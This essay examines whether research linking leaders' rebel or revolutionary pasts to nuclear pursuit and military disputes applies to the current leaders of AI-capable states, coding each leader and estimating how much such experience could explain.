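# Does Evidence on Rebel and Revolutionary Leaders Apply to the States Competing over AI?

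## What did the research on rebel and revolutionary leaders find?

Political scientists have usually explained wars and weapons programs by the threats states face, their wealth, their allies and their form of government. On that view, it matters little who is in charge. Over the past twenty years or so, a smaller group of scholars has returned to studying leaders. They collect the biographies of presidents, kings, prime ministers and dictators, and check whether what these people did before taking office correlates with what their governments did afterwards. Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts (2019), in *Studying Leaders and Elites*, call this the personal biography approach.

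Leaders who once took part in a rebellion have started more military confrontations than other leaders, and have tried more often to build nuclear weapons. Revolutionary leaders have also been quicker to start conflicts with other states. Few of the governments now competing over advanced artificial intelligence are led by a former rebel, though that competition may also reward people who are willing to gamble. Whether the results apply to these governments depends largely on what the researchers counted.

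### Who counts as a rebel, and who as a revolutionary

The main evidence on nuclear weapons comes from *When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2013), the manuscript of an article published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2015. Fuhrmann and Horowitz define a leader as having rebel experience if, before taking office, he or she took part in activities meant to overthrow a state's government. Failed and non-violent rebellions count, as do wars of national liberation. The rebellion need not have brought the leader to power. Several French prime ministers of the 1950s qualify because of what they did during the Second World War, though they reached office years later through ordinary politics.

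*Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (Colgan 2010) uses a stricter definition of a revolutionary leader. The leader must have come to power irregularly, either by leading an armed struggle or through mass demonstrations or an uprising, and must then have transformed the country. Colgan counts a country as transformed if it changed dramatically in at least three of seven areas: the selection and power of the executive, property ownership, the relation of state and religion, the official ideology, the name of the state, the status of ethnic groups and of women, and the existence of a ruling revolutionary council. He excludes leaders whom foreign powers installed after a major war, and the founding government of a new state, because there is no earlier government to compare it with.

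The two definitions classify some well-known leaders differently. Mao Zedong, who led the Communists to victory in China's civil war and then remade the country, fits both. Charles de Gaulle has rebel experience because he fought on in 1940 against the French government that had made peace with Germany, though Fuhrmann and Horowitz concede that the case is awkward because he fought in a regular uniform. He would probably fail Colgan's second requirement, since he strengthened the French presidency but left property, religion and the name of the state much as they were. Jawaharlal Nehru also has rebel experience, although his campaign against British rule was nonviolent. Colgan's rules, read literally, exclude him because he headed independent India's first government.

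Nikita Khrushchev is the hardest of the four to classify. Colgan says he does not qualify because he fought in the Red Army as a young man but did not lead the Russian Revolution, as Lenin and Stalin did. The looser definition can include foot soldiers, although the Red Army was by then defending a government that had already taken power. His classification does not affect the main nuclear results, because Fuhrmann and Horowitz drop a country from the sample once it has the bomb, and the Soviet Union had one before Khrushchev took over. It does matter for any claim about the later leaders of revolutionary regimes.

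Fuhrmann and Horowitz find that the two groups overlap by only 37 percent. The groups also differ greatly in size. Former rebels account for about 36 percent of the observations in the nuclear study, while Colgan classes 84 of 1,076 governments, or about 8 percent, as revolutionary. A finding about one group is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### The pursuit of nuclear weapons

Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000. For each leader in each year, they recorded whether he or she was actively trying to build a nuclear weapon. Earlier datasets recorded this by country, which doesn't show changes of leader. India, for example, had three leaders in 1964, the year it began its pursuit. Fuhrmann and Horowitz had to consult historical records to establish that the third, Lal Bahadur Shastri, started the program.

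They found 41 leaders in 16 countries who pursued nuclear weapons, covering 214 leader-years, or about 3.1 percent of the sample. They classified 29 of the 41 as former rebels. Two countries weigh heavily in that count, because 14 of the 29 governed either France or Yugoslavia, where the top office changed hands quickly during the pursuit. Still, every country on the list except the United States and Britain had at least one former rebel in charge at some point during its pursuit.

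The raw rates show a similar pattern. In the 1980s, leaders with rebel experience were pursuing nuclear weapons in 8.42 percent of their leader-years, and other leaders in 2.15 percent of theirs, a ratio of about four. Raw rates can mislead, though, because former rebels tend to govern particular kinds of country. A state that has just come through a civil war may be more likely both to have a rebel for a leader and to want nuclear weapons. So Fuhrmann and Horowitz ran a logit regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes that estimates how much each factor shifts the odds while holding the others fixed. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not.) They controlled for whether the leader entered office irregularly, recent civil war and the degree of democracy. Their full model adds the number of neighboring states, alliance with a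 superpower, civilian nuclear agreements, income per head, openness to trade and membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In the full model, a former rebel has a nearly 25 percent probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, while a comparable leader without that past has a probability of about 4 percent. The first probability is 6.42 times the second (the relative risk), or 542 percent higher.

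A probability of one in four each year is far above anything in the raw record and does not describe the typical former rebel. The model includes the number of years a leader has spent in power without seeking the bomb, along with its square and cube, because leaders who have not begun a program early on seldom begin one later. Fuhrmann and Horowitz calculated the 25 and 4 percent with all three terms set to zero, as they would be for a leader who has just taken office, and they note that this raises both probabilities. In their model, one year in power without seeking the bomb multiplies the odds by exp(−2.294 + 0.154 − 0.003), or roughly 0.12. That lowers the former rebel's probability from 25 percent to about 4, and the other leader's from 4 percent to about half of one percent. The ratio between them grows a little, but the gap shrinks from some 21 percentage points to about 3. The figures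 also cover leaders who continued a program they had inherited, so they are not probabilities of starting one.

A rebel past raises the probability of pursuing the bomb by a factor that depends on the starting probability. A logit model holds the odds ratio constant, and in the full model that ratio is about 8. For a leader with a very low chance of pursuing the bomb, this means a roughly eightfold rise in probability. The proportional rise is smaller when the chance is already high. Fuhrmann and Horowitz give the example of West Germany in 1974 under Helmut Schmidt, who had no rebel past. Their model gives a 28 percent probability of a bomb program, and 76 percent if a former rebel had been chancellor, which is less than a threefold rise.

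The published article seems to put the effect slightly lower than the manuscript does. *Rebel With A Bomb*, a summary Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2015) wrote when the article came out, describes former rebels as five times more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This could be a loose rendering of the 542 percent. But in the summary's example, replacing Ukraine's President Leonid Kuchma with a former rebel in 1994 raises the probability from 9 to 38 percent, which implies an odds ratio of about 6. Starting from 4 percent, that odds ratio produces a relative risk of about five, which fits the summary's wording. Some of the coding may also have changed, since the summary names Ali Khamenei as the Iranian leader who sought the bomb, while the manuscript lists Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani and Mohammad Khatami. The result supports an estimate of roughly five or six times for a new leader, but not a much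 more precise one.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz checked the finding in many ways. The table shows the results of their main models and six of the checks, with coefficients converted into odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between former rebels and other leaders.

| Version of the test | Observations | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No controls except time | 8,710 | 5.0 |
| Controls for how rebels come to power, plus borders | 7,974 | 4.5 |
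| All controls | 6,949 | 8.1 |
| All controls, with disputes and rivalries in place of borders | 6,879 | 5.6 |
| Comparison within countries only (country fixed effects) | 621 | 10.2 |
| Matched sample | 4,062 | 12.0 |
| Starting a program, leaving out continuation | 6,751 | 10.3 |
| One observation per leader | 1,175 | 4.2 |
| Added control for personalist dictatorship | 6,671 | 7.2 |
| Only leaders who entered office by regular means | 5,234 | 5.9 |

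The effect never comes close to disappearing, but the headline relative risk of 6.42 comes from the main model with the largest effect. The other three give figures closer to 5. The last row shows that the effect persists among leaders who came in through elections or normal succession, where it should vanish if it were really an effect of seizing power in a coup.

The result also holds without France and Yugoslavia, without de Gaulle and Israel's David Ben-Gurion, without the poorest countries, and when the analysis covers only the years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It holds, too, when non-violent rebels are moved into the comparison group. The choice of nuclear data made the hypothesis harder to support, because the dataset leaves out Argentina, Egypt, Syria and Taiwan, which were all plausible cases of pursuit and were led by former rebels at the time.

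### Starting military disputes

The second body of evidence concerns the use of force. Researchers studying this mostly count militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. These range from a naval show of strength to full-scale war, so they are far more common than nuclear programs.

Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis built a database of leaders' lives for their book *Why Leaders Fight*. It covers 1875 to 2004, according to *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, Serwer's (2016) review of the book. Ellis, Stam and Horowitz (2016) report in *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?* that, across more than 2,500 leaders, taking part in a rebellion and serving in the military without seeing combat were the two experiences that did most to make a leader prone to risk. Fuhrmann and Horowitz also cite research in which former rebels were more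 likely to start militarized disputes and wars. Ellis and colleagues don't give the size of the rebel effect, and there is no good reason to assume that it matches the size of the nuclear effect.

How much a leader's background matters depends on the country's institutions. Ellis and colleagues combined leaders' experiences into a single risk score, and found that the score made much more difference to whether a country went to war in autocracies than in democracies. They think this is because fewer people can stop an autocrat, and they give Mao and Stalin as examples. The result is for the whole score, and rebel experience is only one part of it. The nuclear findings seem to depend less on institutions, possibly because of secrecy. Fuhrmann and Horowitz point out that even democratic leaders have been fairly free to make their own decisions about nuclear programs.

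There are many exceptions. Serwer points to José Figueres of Costa Rica, who abolished his country's army even though his background put him among the riskier leaders. He also questions some of the coding. In the war data, Franjo Tudjman of Croatia is coded as responsible for starting the Bosnian war, while Slobodan Milosevic of Serbia gets little of the blame. Such mistakes need not bias the average, but deciding who started a war is often a matter of judgment.

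Colgan looked at 170 countries from 1945 to 2001 and counted the disputes in which each state was trying to change the status quo. For an otherwise average state without large oil exports, he estimates 0.16 such disputes a year under a revolutionary government and 0.11 under any other, a difference of 46 percent. For revolutionary governments in oil-exporting states, the estimate rises to 0.39. Leaders who had come to power by force without transforming their countries did not behave like the revolutionaries, which is in slight tension with the idea that rebellion alone matters. In *Measuring Revolution* (2012), a later dataset that runs to 2004, Colgan again found that revolutionary leaders were more prone to international conflict, and also that they were younger and stayed in office longer.

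Outside the oil states, revolution has a modest effect on disputes compared with the nuclear result. The contrast is partly because a rare outcome can become several times more likely and still be rare. But the two results also concern different groups and outcomes, so the sixfold figure doesn't measure how aggressive former rebels are in general.

### Why a rebel past might matter

Selection may explain much of the pattern. Coups and rebellions fail far more often than they succeed, as Ellis and colleagues observe, so anyone who chooses to help lead one accepts a risk that most people would refuse. On this account, rebellion selects people who were already willing to take risks rather than making them so, and they remain willing once they govern. They would therefore be more willing to pursue a nuclear program, which can bring sanctions, isolation and even a preventive attack before the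 weapon is ready.

Rebels may also learn from success that force works. Those who become heads of government have survived, and many of them won. Reaching the highest office this way "reinforces that taking up arms works," as Horowitz put it in the University of Pennsylvania's *Political Science Prof at Penn Explores ‘Why Leaders Fight’*. *The Experiences That Matter I* (Horowitz, Stam and Ellis, 2015) similarly traces the readiness of Mao and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya to use force partly to their personal beliefs about what violence can achieve. Such leaders need not enjoy danger. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that Mao, having seen military pressure succeed during the civil war, did not regard his later threats as especially risky, even when outsiders did. The same overconfidence could lead a former rebel to underestimate what a bomb will cost and overestimate the chance of getting one.

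The other explanation concerns independence. Former rebels have seen firsthand how easily a government can fall, and many fought to free their country from a foreign power. Fuhrmann and Horowitz argue that they therefore value nuclear weapons as protection against invasion and have little trust in an ally's promise to defend them. De Gaulle feared the Soviet Union more than the United States, yet he withdrew France from NATO's military command and insisted on a French bomb. Ben-Gurion concluded from the fight for Israel's independence that no outside power could guarantee its survival. Japan's leaders since the 1950s, none of them former rebels, have generally trusted the American guarantee and not built nuclear weapons.

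One result favors this last explanation. Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that alliances with nuclear-armed states seemed to deter leaders from seeking the bomb only if those leaders had no rebel experience. This fits the idea that former rebels distrust guarantees, but I hesitate to rely on it because an overconfident leader who takes risks might ignore an alliance too.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz say that they cannot tell which mechanism matters most and that they may have missed others. The whole field shares this difficulty. Krcmaric and colleagues write that a leader's past can affect policy through the leader's beliefs, skills, and material interests, and through how other people see the leader. For example, if neighboring governments assume that a former guerrilla is dangerous and arm against him, he may want nuclear weapons for reasons unrelated to his character.

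The leader's effect on conflict is even harder to isolate after a revolution. Colgan argues that a revolution also removes institutions that might restrain a leader and leaves a population already organized to fight. Colgan and Weeks (2015) develop the point about institutions in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*. In *Revolutionary Pathways*, Colgan and Lucas (2017) distinguish the upheaval of the revolution, which disrupts a country's established relations with other states, from the conduct of the leader who emerges. The leader's biography would explain less of the conflict if the upheaval caused much of it.

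### How far to trust the findings

All of this evidence is observational, and people who join rebellions differ from those who don't in ways that no dataset records. Fuhrmann and Horowitz tried to address this problem with a matched sample. They sorted the leader-years into 546 groups by manner of entry into office, recent civil war, level of democracy, number of borders and income, dropped any group that lacked either rebels or non-rebels, and compared the two within each remaining group. Rebel experience was still associated with pursuing nuclear weapons. But matching can only balance what someone has measured. For example, a country's sense of humiliation after an occupation could produce both rebel leaders and a desire for nuclear weapons, and the matching would not account for it.

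The number of pursuers is also small. Although the data cover thousands of leader-years, the result rests on 41 people in 16 countries. Some of their decisions were hardly independent, since seven French leaders in five years were in effect sharing one program. In the full model, the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from about 3 to about 23. With one observation per leader, it runs from about 1.2 to 15. There is therefore good evidence of some positive association but poor evidence of its size. There is also no second study to average the result with. As of 2024, Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues (2024), in *Who Pursues the Bomb?*, could find no other systematic work on leaders' biographies and the pursuit of nuclear weapons.

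The definition of "rebel" is also broad. It includes Mao, who spent two decades at war, Nehru, who spent years in a campaign of civil disobedience, and French politicians who resisted a foreign occupation. These experiences may not select for the same temperament or teach the same lesson. Fuhrmann and Horowitz wanted to separate terrorism from armed rebellion but did not have the data. The definition covers more than a third of all leader-years, which is useful for statistics but makes it hard to use the finding to judge any one person.

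The country fixed-effects test compares each country only with itself at other times, to answer the objection that some countries are simply more inclined than others both to produce rebels and to want the bomb. Countries that never sought nuclear weapons show no change to explain, so they drop out, which removes 91 percent of the sample and leaves 621 leader-years. Among these, pursuit is still much more likely under former rebels, and this is probably the best single reason to think that the leader matters as well as the country. The result concerns the timing of pursuit in countries that sought the bomb at some point. It does not cover the much larger number that never tried, including many with former rebels in power.

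## Which states matter for AI, and do any of their leaders have a rebel past?

Most of the countries that Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied have little influence over the development of advanced AI. Their findings apply directly to AI only if former rebels lead some of the countries that have significant influence. A state is AI-capable if it is home to developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models, has a large amount of AI computing capacity, or controls an essential part of the supply chain.

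### Computing capacity, developers and chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks where specialized AI chips end up, published the newest estimates of computing capacity in October 2026. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries combined received about 18 percent.

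The American share has hardly changed since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put it at about 75 percent and China's at 15. China's apparent drop from 15 to 10 percent may not be real, because the earlier figure compares the performance of large clusters, while the later one tracks chips through customs records. China's capacity is also hard to observe. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the cluster figures for China as lower bounds, and official trade records miss many smuggled chips.

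Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That implies a total of roughly 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million, so China would have had roughly 12 percent. Epoch's range for smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the rest of China's stock is held fixed, China's share would be between 9 and 17 percent, and even 17 percent is less than a quarter of the American share.

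Frontier developers are even more concentrated. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, with China a distant second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as the main source of AI computing power inside China. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

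Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Some of their machines are in other countries, which adds to the American lead by giving the US government influence over capacity abroad.

Smaller countries matter because of their place in the supply chain. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI tracks three critical components, including high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins the parts of a chip to its memory. TSMC also does much of this packaging, and the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. A government that can stop any of these shipments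 has leverage over both the United States and China, but not equally. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in semiconductor supply.

Export totals are a poor measure of this kind of control. China supplies 18 percent of the world's AI-related exports, Taiwan 12 percent and Hong Kong 11 percent, according to a study by the insurer Allianz Trade summarized in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. Hong Kong exports almost as much as Taiwan but has no company comparable to TSMC.

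### A ranking in three groups

The United States matters most, followed by China. A second group of ten states each have a major developer, large capacity or a hold on the supply chain. Taiwan ranks highest among them because nobody can replace TSMC quickly, and the Netherlands and South Korea come next for similar reasons. Japan supplies materials and equipment to chipmakers. The United Kingdom and France have well-known AI laboratories but little computing capacity, while the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, energy and large construction plans. The most debatable members are Israel, included for its chip design, and India, included for its engineers and huge market. The order within this second group is a matter of judgment because there is no definitive index.

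Which states matter for AI may also change. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that by 2031 China will own around 15 percent of the world's computing capacity, Europe 5 percent, and all other countries except the United States 11 percent. The largest projects planned in those other countries add up to almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 gigawatts forecast for all of Europe, although they are more likely to fail. If most of them go ahead, the rulers of the Gulf states could matter more for AI than most European prime ministers.

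Russia, North Korea and Iran make up the last group. They have no frontier developer, little capacity and no essential supplier, so they are not AI-capable states. They belong in the count because they can use AI that others have built, steal it, or attack the places that house it. Iran has already threatened such an attack. In *Tehran Games*, Azizi (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Mohsen Rezaei, a senior Iranian official and former guerrilla, said the dozens of data centers under construction in the Gulf would be legitimate targets if the war with the United States and Israel resumed.

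### The leaders and their pasts

Fuhrmann and Horowitz count nonviolent activity as rebel experience only if the person aimed to depose the leader in power. Taken literally, that would cover almost any opposition politician who marched for a president's resignation, so applying two versions of the rule is more useful. The broad version counts any campaign outside ordinary legal politics to bring down a government, peaceful or not. The narrow version counts only armed struggle, coups and underground groups that use or prepare for force.

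The dataset stops in 2000, so the codings below come instead from applying the two rules to well-known facts about each leader's life. The rows for Britain and Israel cover several people, so that a change of prime minister would not alter the result.

| State | Leader | Fact that decides the coding | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Donald Trump | In business before his first term; already president in January 2021 | No, but disputable | No |
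| China | Xi Jinping | Born in 1953, after the Communist victory | No | No |
| Taiwan | Lai Ching-te | Doctor who entered politics after martial law had ended | No | No |
| Netherlands | Rob Jetten | Born in 1987; career in party politics | No | No |
| South Korea | Lee Jae-myung | Lawyer; fought martial law in 2024 through parliament | No | No |
| Japan | Sanae Takaichi | Career in parliamentary politics | No | No |
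| United Kingdom | All prime ministers since 1945 | None joined an attempt to overthrow a government | No | No |
| France | Emmanuel Macron | Civil servant and banker before politics | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Mohamed bin Zayed | Member of the ruling family; served in its armed forces | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Mohammed bin Salman | Rose by royal appointment | No | No |
| Israel | Benjamin Netanyahu and his main rivals, Naftali Bennett and Gadi Eisenkot | Born after independence; served in the state's army | No | No |
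| India | Narendra Modi | Worked underground against the Emergency of 1975–77 | Yes | No |
| Russia | Vladimir Putin | KGB officer, then a city official | No | No |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | Inherited power; born decades after the state's founding | No | No |
| Iran | Mojtaba Khamenei | Nine years old at the time of the revolution | No | No |

### Opposition to emergency rule

Modi is the only leader in the table with a good claim to rebel experience. In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared an emergency, suspended civil liberties and jailed her opponents. Modi was 24 and working for the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, a Hindu nationalist organization that the government then banned. He went into hiding in his home state of Gujarat, where he helped distribute banned pamphlets and shelter other activists. The opposition's campaign was mostly peaceful and ended when Gandhi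 called an election in 1977 and lost. Modi meets the broad rule because he risked prison to remove the leader in power, but he fails the narrow one because he did not take up arms and the opposition wanted to restore the constitution.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz may not have counted Modi as a former rebel. In their list of leaders who pursued nuclear weapons, they do not mark Zulfikar Ali Bhutto of Pakistan as one, although he went to jail in 1968 while leading protests against the military ruler Ayub Khan. Nor do they mark Indira Gandhi, whom the British imprisoned in 1942 during the struggle for independence. Both look at least as rebellious as the young Modi. They do mark John Vorster of South Africa, whom the wartime government interned for his part in a pro-German movement with a sabotage wing. The coders seem to have required more than protest and imprisonment, though Nehru's inclusion shows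 that they weren't consistent.

South Korea's Lee Jae-myung is a more recent comparison. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, Lee climbed a fence to get into the National Assembly, which voted the decree down and later impeached Yoon. Lee wanted to remove Yoon, but he used the legislature's own powers to do it. A rule that counted him as a rebel would also count anyone who has voted for an impeachment.

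The answer also depends on which states are on the list. Adding Malaysia would add another case much like Modi's. The country is a growing hub for data centers, and Epoch AI finds trade records consistent with about $3 billion worth of chips passing through it to China illegally. Anwar Ibrahim, who became its prime minister in 2022, led mass protests in 1998 for the removal of Mahathir Mohamad and then spent years in prison.

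After losing the 2020 election, Trump tried to have the result overturned, and on January 6, 2021, a crowd of his supporters stormed the Capitol. The House of Representatives impeached him for inciting insurrection, the Senate acquitted him, and he denies wrongdoing. These events came before his second term, so they could arguably count as experience before taking office, but they aren't the kind of experience the nuclear study measured. Its rule concerns people who try to depose the leader in power, and Trump was that leader. Political scientists have a separate category for incumbents who try to stay in office unlawfully.

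### Soldiers, spies and princes

Several leaders in the table have served in armies or intelligence services, which can be dangerous but is service to a state rather than rebellion against one. Fuhrmann and Horowitz accept that military and rebel experience have something in common, but expect the preoccupation with national independence to be particular to rebels. Adding military service to their model did not change the nuclear result.

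Putin spent about 16 years in the KGB, the Soviet security service. The closest he came to a rebellion was in August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. He worked for the mayor of Leningrad, who opposed the coup, and he resigned from the KGB during the crisis, which put him on the mayor's side. Mohammed bin Salman replaced his cousin as Saudi crown prince in 2017 and later had many princes and businessmen detained. He consolidated power ruthlessly, but he did so within the monarchy and with the king's authority.

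None of this means that these leaders are cautious, since Ellis and colleagues also linked military service without combat to risk-taking.

### Iran

Iran is the hardest state to code because it is unclear which person to code. It was clear until February 28, 2026, when a US-Israeli airstrike killed Ali Khamenei, supreme leader since 1989. Khamenei had been a prominent opponent of the Shah, the monarch whom the revolution overthrew in 1979, according to Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*, an AFP profile. He would count as a former rebel under either rule, so the zero in the narrow column is less than a year old.

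The Assembly of Experts, a clerical body, chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him in March. Mojtaba Khamenei was born in September 1969. He was nine when the Shah fell and took no part in the revolution. He joined the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps in about 1987 and served in the last part of the war with Iraq, fighting for a revolutionary government that was already in power.

It is less certain whether he rules. He was hurt in the strike that killed his father and has not appeared in public since. Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, report that he did not even send a written message to the main funeral ceremonies for his father. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reported that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures had been making the decisions since the killing. Azizi, writing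 in December, thinks Khamenei is now consolidating power through people he trusts. Both accounts could be right, since they are five months apart.

The most important of those people is Rezaei, whom Khamenei chose in August to run the Supreme National Security Council. Azizi thinks the post effectively makes Rezaei the supreme leader's representative on war and peace. The Shah's secret police held Rezaei in solitary confinement for five months when he was 17. He later joined Mansouroun, an Islamist guerrilla group, and set up branches in seven provinces. He led the Revolutionary Guards from 1981 to 1997. He would easily meet the narrow rule if he were officially the country's leader.

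In their manuscript, Fuhrmann and Horowitz code Iran's presidents, not its supreme leaders, so the person to code is President Masoud Pezeshkian. He was 24 when the revolution succeeded, old enough to have taken part. He served in the Shah's army from 1973 to 1975 and joined the Guards in 1980, after the revolution. If he joined the 1978 protests as a student, he could count as a former rebel under a literal reading of the broad rule. But Fuhrmann and Horowitz code President Rafsanjani as a former rebel and not his successor Khatami, a cleric who had also supported the revolution, so sympathy and presence seem not to have been enough. The best coding for Pezeshkian is "uncertain" under the broad rule and "no" under the narrow one.

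The supreme leader outranks the president and has the final word on war, so Mojtaba Khamenei belongs in the table. But the reasons for expecting rebels to take risks apply to whoever makes the decision. If Khamenei is too badly injured to govern, or leaves military matters to Rezaei, then Rezaei, a former guerrilla, is deciding whether to fire missiles at data centers. That is the closest any former rebel now comes to affecting AI directly, and it doesn't involve building AI.

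### The count, and why it is so low

Under the narrow rule, none of the 15 states has a former rebel as its leader. Under the broad rule, only India does, or about 7 percent of the states. Treating Rezaei as Iran's real decision-maker raises the counts to one and two. Even if Trump were also included, the broad count would be three, or 20 percent. In the nuclear sample, former rebels accounted for about 36 percent of leader-years.

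Chance is unlikely to explain that gap. If each of the 15 leaders independently had a 36 percent probability of being a former rebel, we would expect five or six former rebels among them. The probability of finding none would be 0.64^15, or about one in 800. The probability would be about 1.2 percent for at most one and about 5 percent for at most two. Weighting states by computing capacity widens the gap, since the United States and China together have more than 80 percent of that capacity.

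The comparison isn't quite fair, because these states were never typical. The nuclear sample contains many poor and newly independent countries, and it drops countries once they have nuclear weapons. But at least nine of the same 15 states had a former rebel as leader at some point after 1945. Fuhrmann and Horowitz mark at least one leader as a former rebel in each of China, France, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Russia and South Korea, and they also describe Chiang Kai-shek of Taiwan as one.

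Much of the decline is due to age. The Second World War, the Chinese civil war and the campaigns against colonial rule produced many rebels within a few decades, and some of them governed for a long time. Anyone who was 20 in 1945 would now be 101. The Iranian revolution came later, but someone who was 20 in 1979 is now 67.

South Korea and Taiwan also replaced military or one-party rule with elections, and a coup is no longer a realistic way to reach office in either. In China and North Korea, power passes through the party or family that the revolution put in place, which tends to keep out anyone inclined to rebel. Wealth probably matters too. Data centers and chip factories need reliable electricity, foreign investors and years of political calm, and countries with these conditions have seldom had a recent civil war that could bring a rebel to power. Rebels still take power elsewhere,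 as Ahmed al-Sharaa did in Syria in December 2024.

### Likely successors

The likely successors would not change this answer much. In China, any plausible successor to Xi was born after 1949, too late to have fought in the revolution. The leading candidates in the United States, Japan and western Europe are conventional politicians, and the next rulers of the Gulf monarchies will come from the ruling families. When Modi leaves, India may no longer have a leader who counts as a rebel even under a broad definition, because Amit Shah, his closest ally, and Rahul Gandhi, the main opposition leader, were both children during the Emergency. Russia could get a rebel leader only through a breakdown like the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin's attempted mutiny in 2023.

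South Korea is the democracy most likely to add a case under the broad rule, because many of its senior politicians were student activists against the dictatorships of the 1970s and 1980s. Moon Jae-in, president from 2017 to 2022, went to jail in 1975 for protesting against Park Chung-hee. Kim Min-seok, whom Lee appointed prime minister in 2025, served a prison term for his activism in the 1980s. As with Modi, their experience may not resemble that of Mao or Ben-Gurion.

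Iran is the most likely addition under the narrow rule, because Khamenei's health is uncertain and some of the older clerics who might replace him were active against the Shah. The constitution requires the supreme leader to be a qualified Islamic jurist, which rules out Rezaei, a career soldier with a doctorate in economics.

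## What can the findings say about leaders who were never rebels?

Fuhrmann and Horowitz compared former rebels with all other leaders and reported the difference between the two groups' averages. That difference can't be used to rank leaders within the second group, which includes nearly all the leaders who matter for AI.

The model gives different probabilities for different non-rebels: about 4 percent for a new leader of a typical country, 9 percent for Kuchma in Ukraine and 28 percent for Schmidt in West Germany. But these differences come almost entirely from the countries. Apart from rebel experience, the only facts about the leader in the model are how he took office and how long he has governed without seeking the bomb. Kuchma and Schmidt had both just won office by regular means, so swapping them would not have changed either country's probability. Similarly, Xi and Trump would differ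 in the model only by their countries and their years in power.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz also found that a country was about 17 times more likely to start a nuclear program when a former rebel replaced a non-rebel than when one non-rebel replaced another. Most AI-capable states can expect one non-rebel to follow another, which is only the baseline in this comparison.

Ranking leaders who were never rebels requires some other fact about them. Matsuura and colleagues tested education, controlling for rebel experience. Leaders who had studied in a Western nuclear power were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, while those who had studied anywhere in the West were on average less likely to. The researchers suggest that students in a nuclear power see how the bomb benefits a country's security and status. That explanation can't apply to Indira Gandhi, whose Oxford education they mention, because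 she studied there before Britain had a bomb. The study also leaves out the United States, Britain and France, so it is little help in comparing Trump with other leaders.

### How much of the pursuit rebel experience could explain

Epidemiologists often estimate how much of a disease would disappear if nobody were exposed to some cause of it, such as smoking. They call this the population attributable fraction. The usual formula, which Morton Levin introduced for smoking and lung cancer, is

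share = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

where p is the proportion of people exposed and RR is the relative risk. Here the exposure is rebel experience and the outcome is nuclear weapons pursuit.

If former rebels account for 360 of 1,000 leader-years, and non-rebels pursue nuclear weapons in 1 percent of their years, the 640 non-rebel years produce 6.4 years of pursuit. With a relative risk of 6.42, the 360 rebel years produce 23.1, for a total of 29.5. If the former rebels had pursued them at the same rate as non-rebels, the total would have been 10. The difference, 19.5, is 66 percent of 29.5.

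| Former rebels among leaders | Relative risk | Share of pursuit due to rebel experience | Overall rate, as a multiple of the non-rebel rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 percent, as in the nuclear sample | 6.42 | 66 percent | 2.95 |
| 36 percent | 3.9, the raw ratio for the 1980s | 51 percent | 2.05 |
| 1 in 15 | 6.42 | 27 percent | 1.36 |
| None | Any | 0 | 1 |

These figures are illustrative and assume that rebel experience causes the extra pursuit. Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin’s population attributable fraction*, show that the formula is generally wrong when a third factor affects both the exposure and the outcome, even if the relative risk is adjusted for that factor. They recommend instead multiplying (RR − 1)/RR by the share of cases that had the exposure. Since 29 of the 41 leaders who pursued the bomb were former rebels, this gives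 about 60 percent. Counting years of pursuit instead of leaders gives about 62 percent. So if the effect is causal and the relative risk is about right, rebel experience accounts for between half and two-thirds of the pursuit. If wars and occupations produce both rebel leaders and nuclear programs in ways that the controls miss, rebel experience accounts for less.

The last column of the table could be read as evidence that an AI race without former rebels would be safer. The overall rate of pursuit in the nuclear sample is nearly three times what it would be with no rebels in power, so their absence would seem to remove nearly two-thirds of the danger. Some cases also fit this reading. Fuhrmann and Horowitz note that the first leaders of independent Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had no rebel past, and all three countries gave up the nuclear weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

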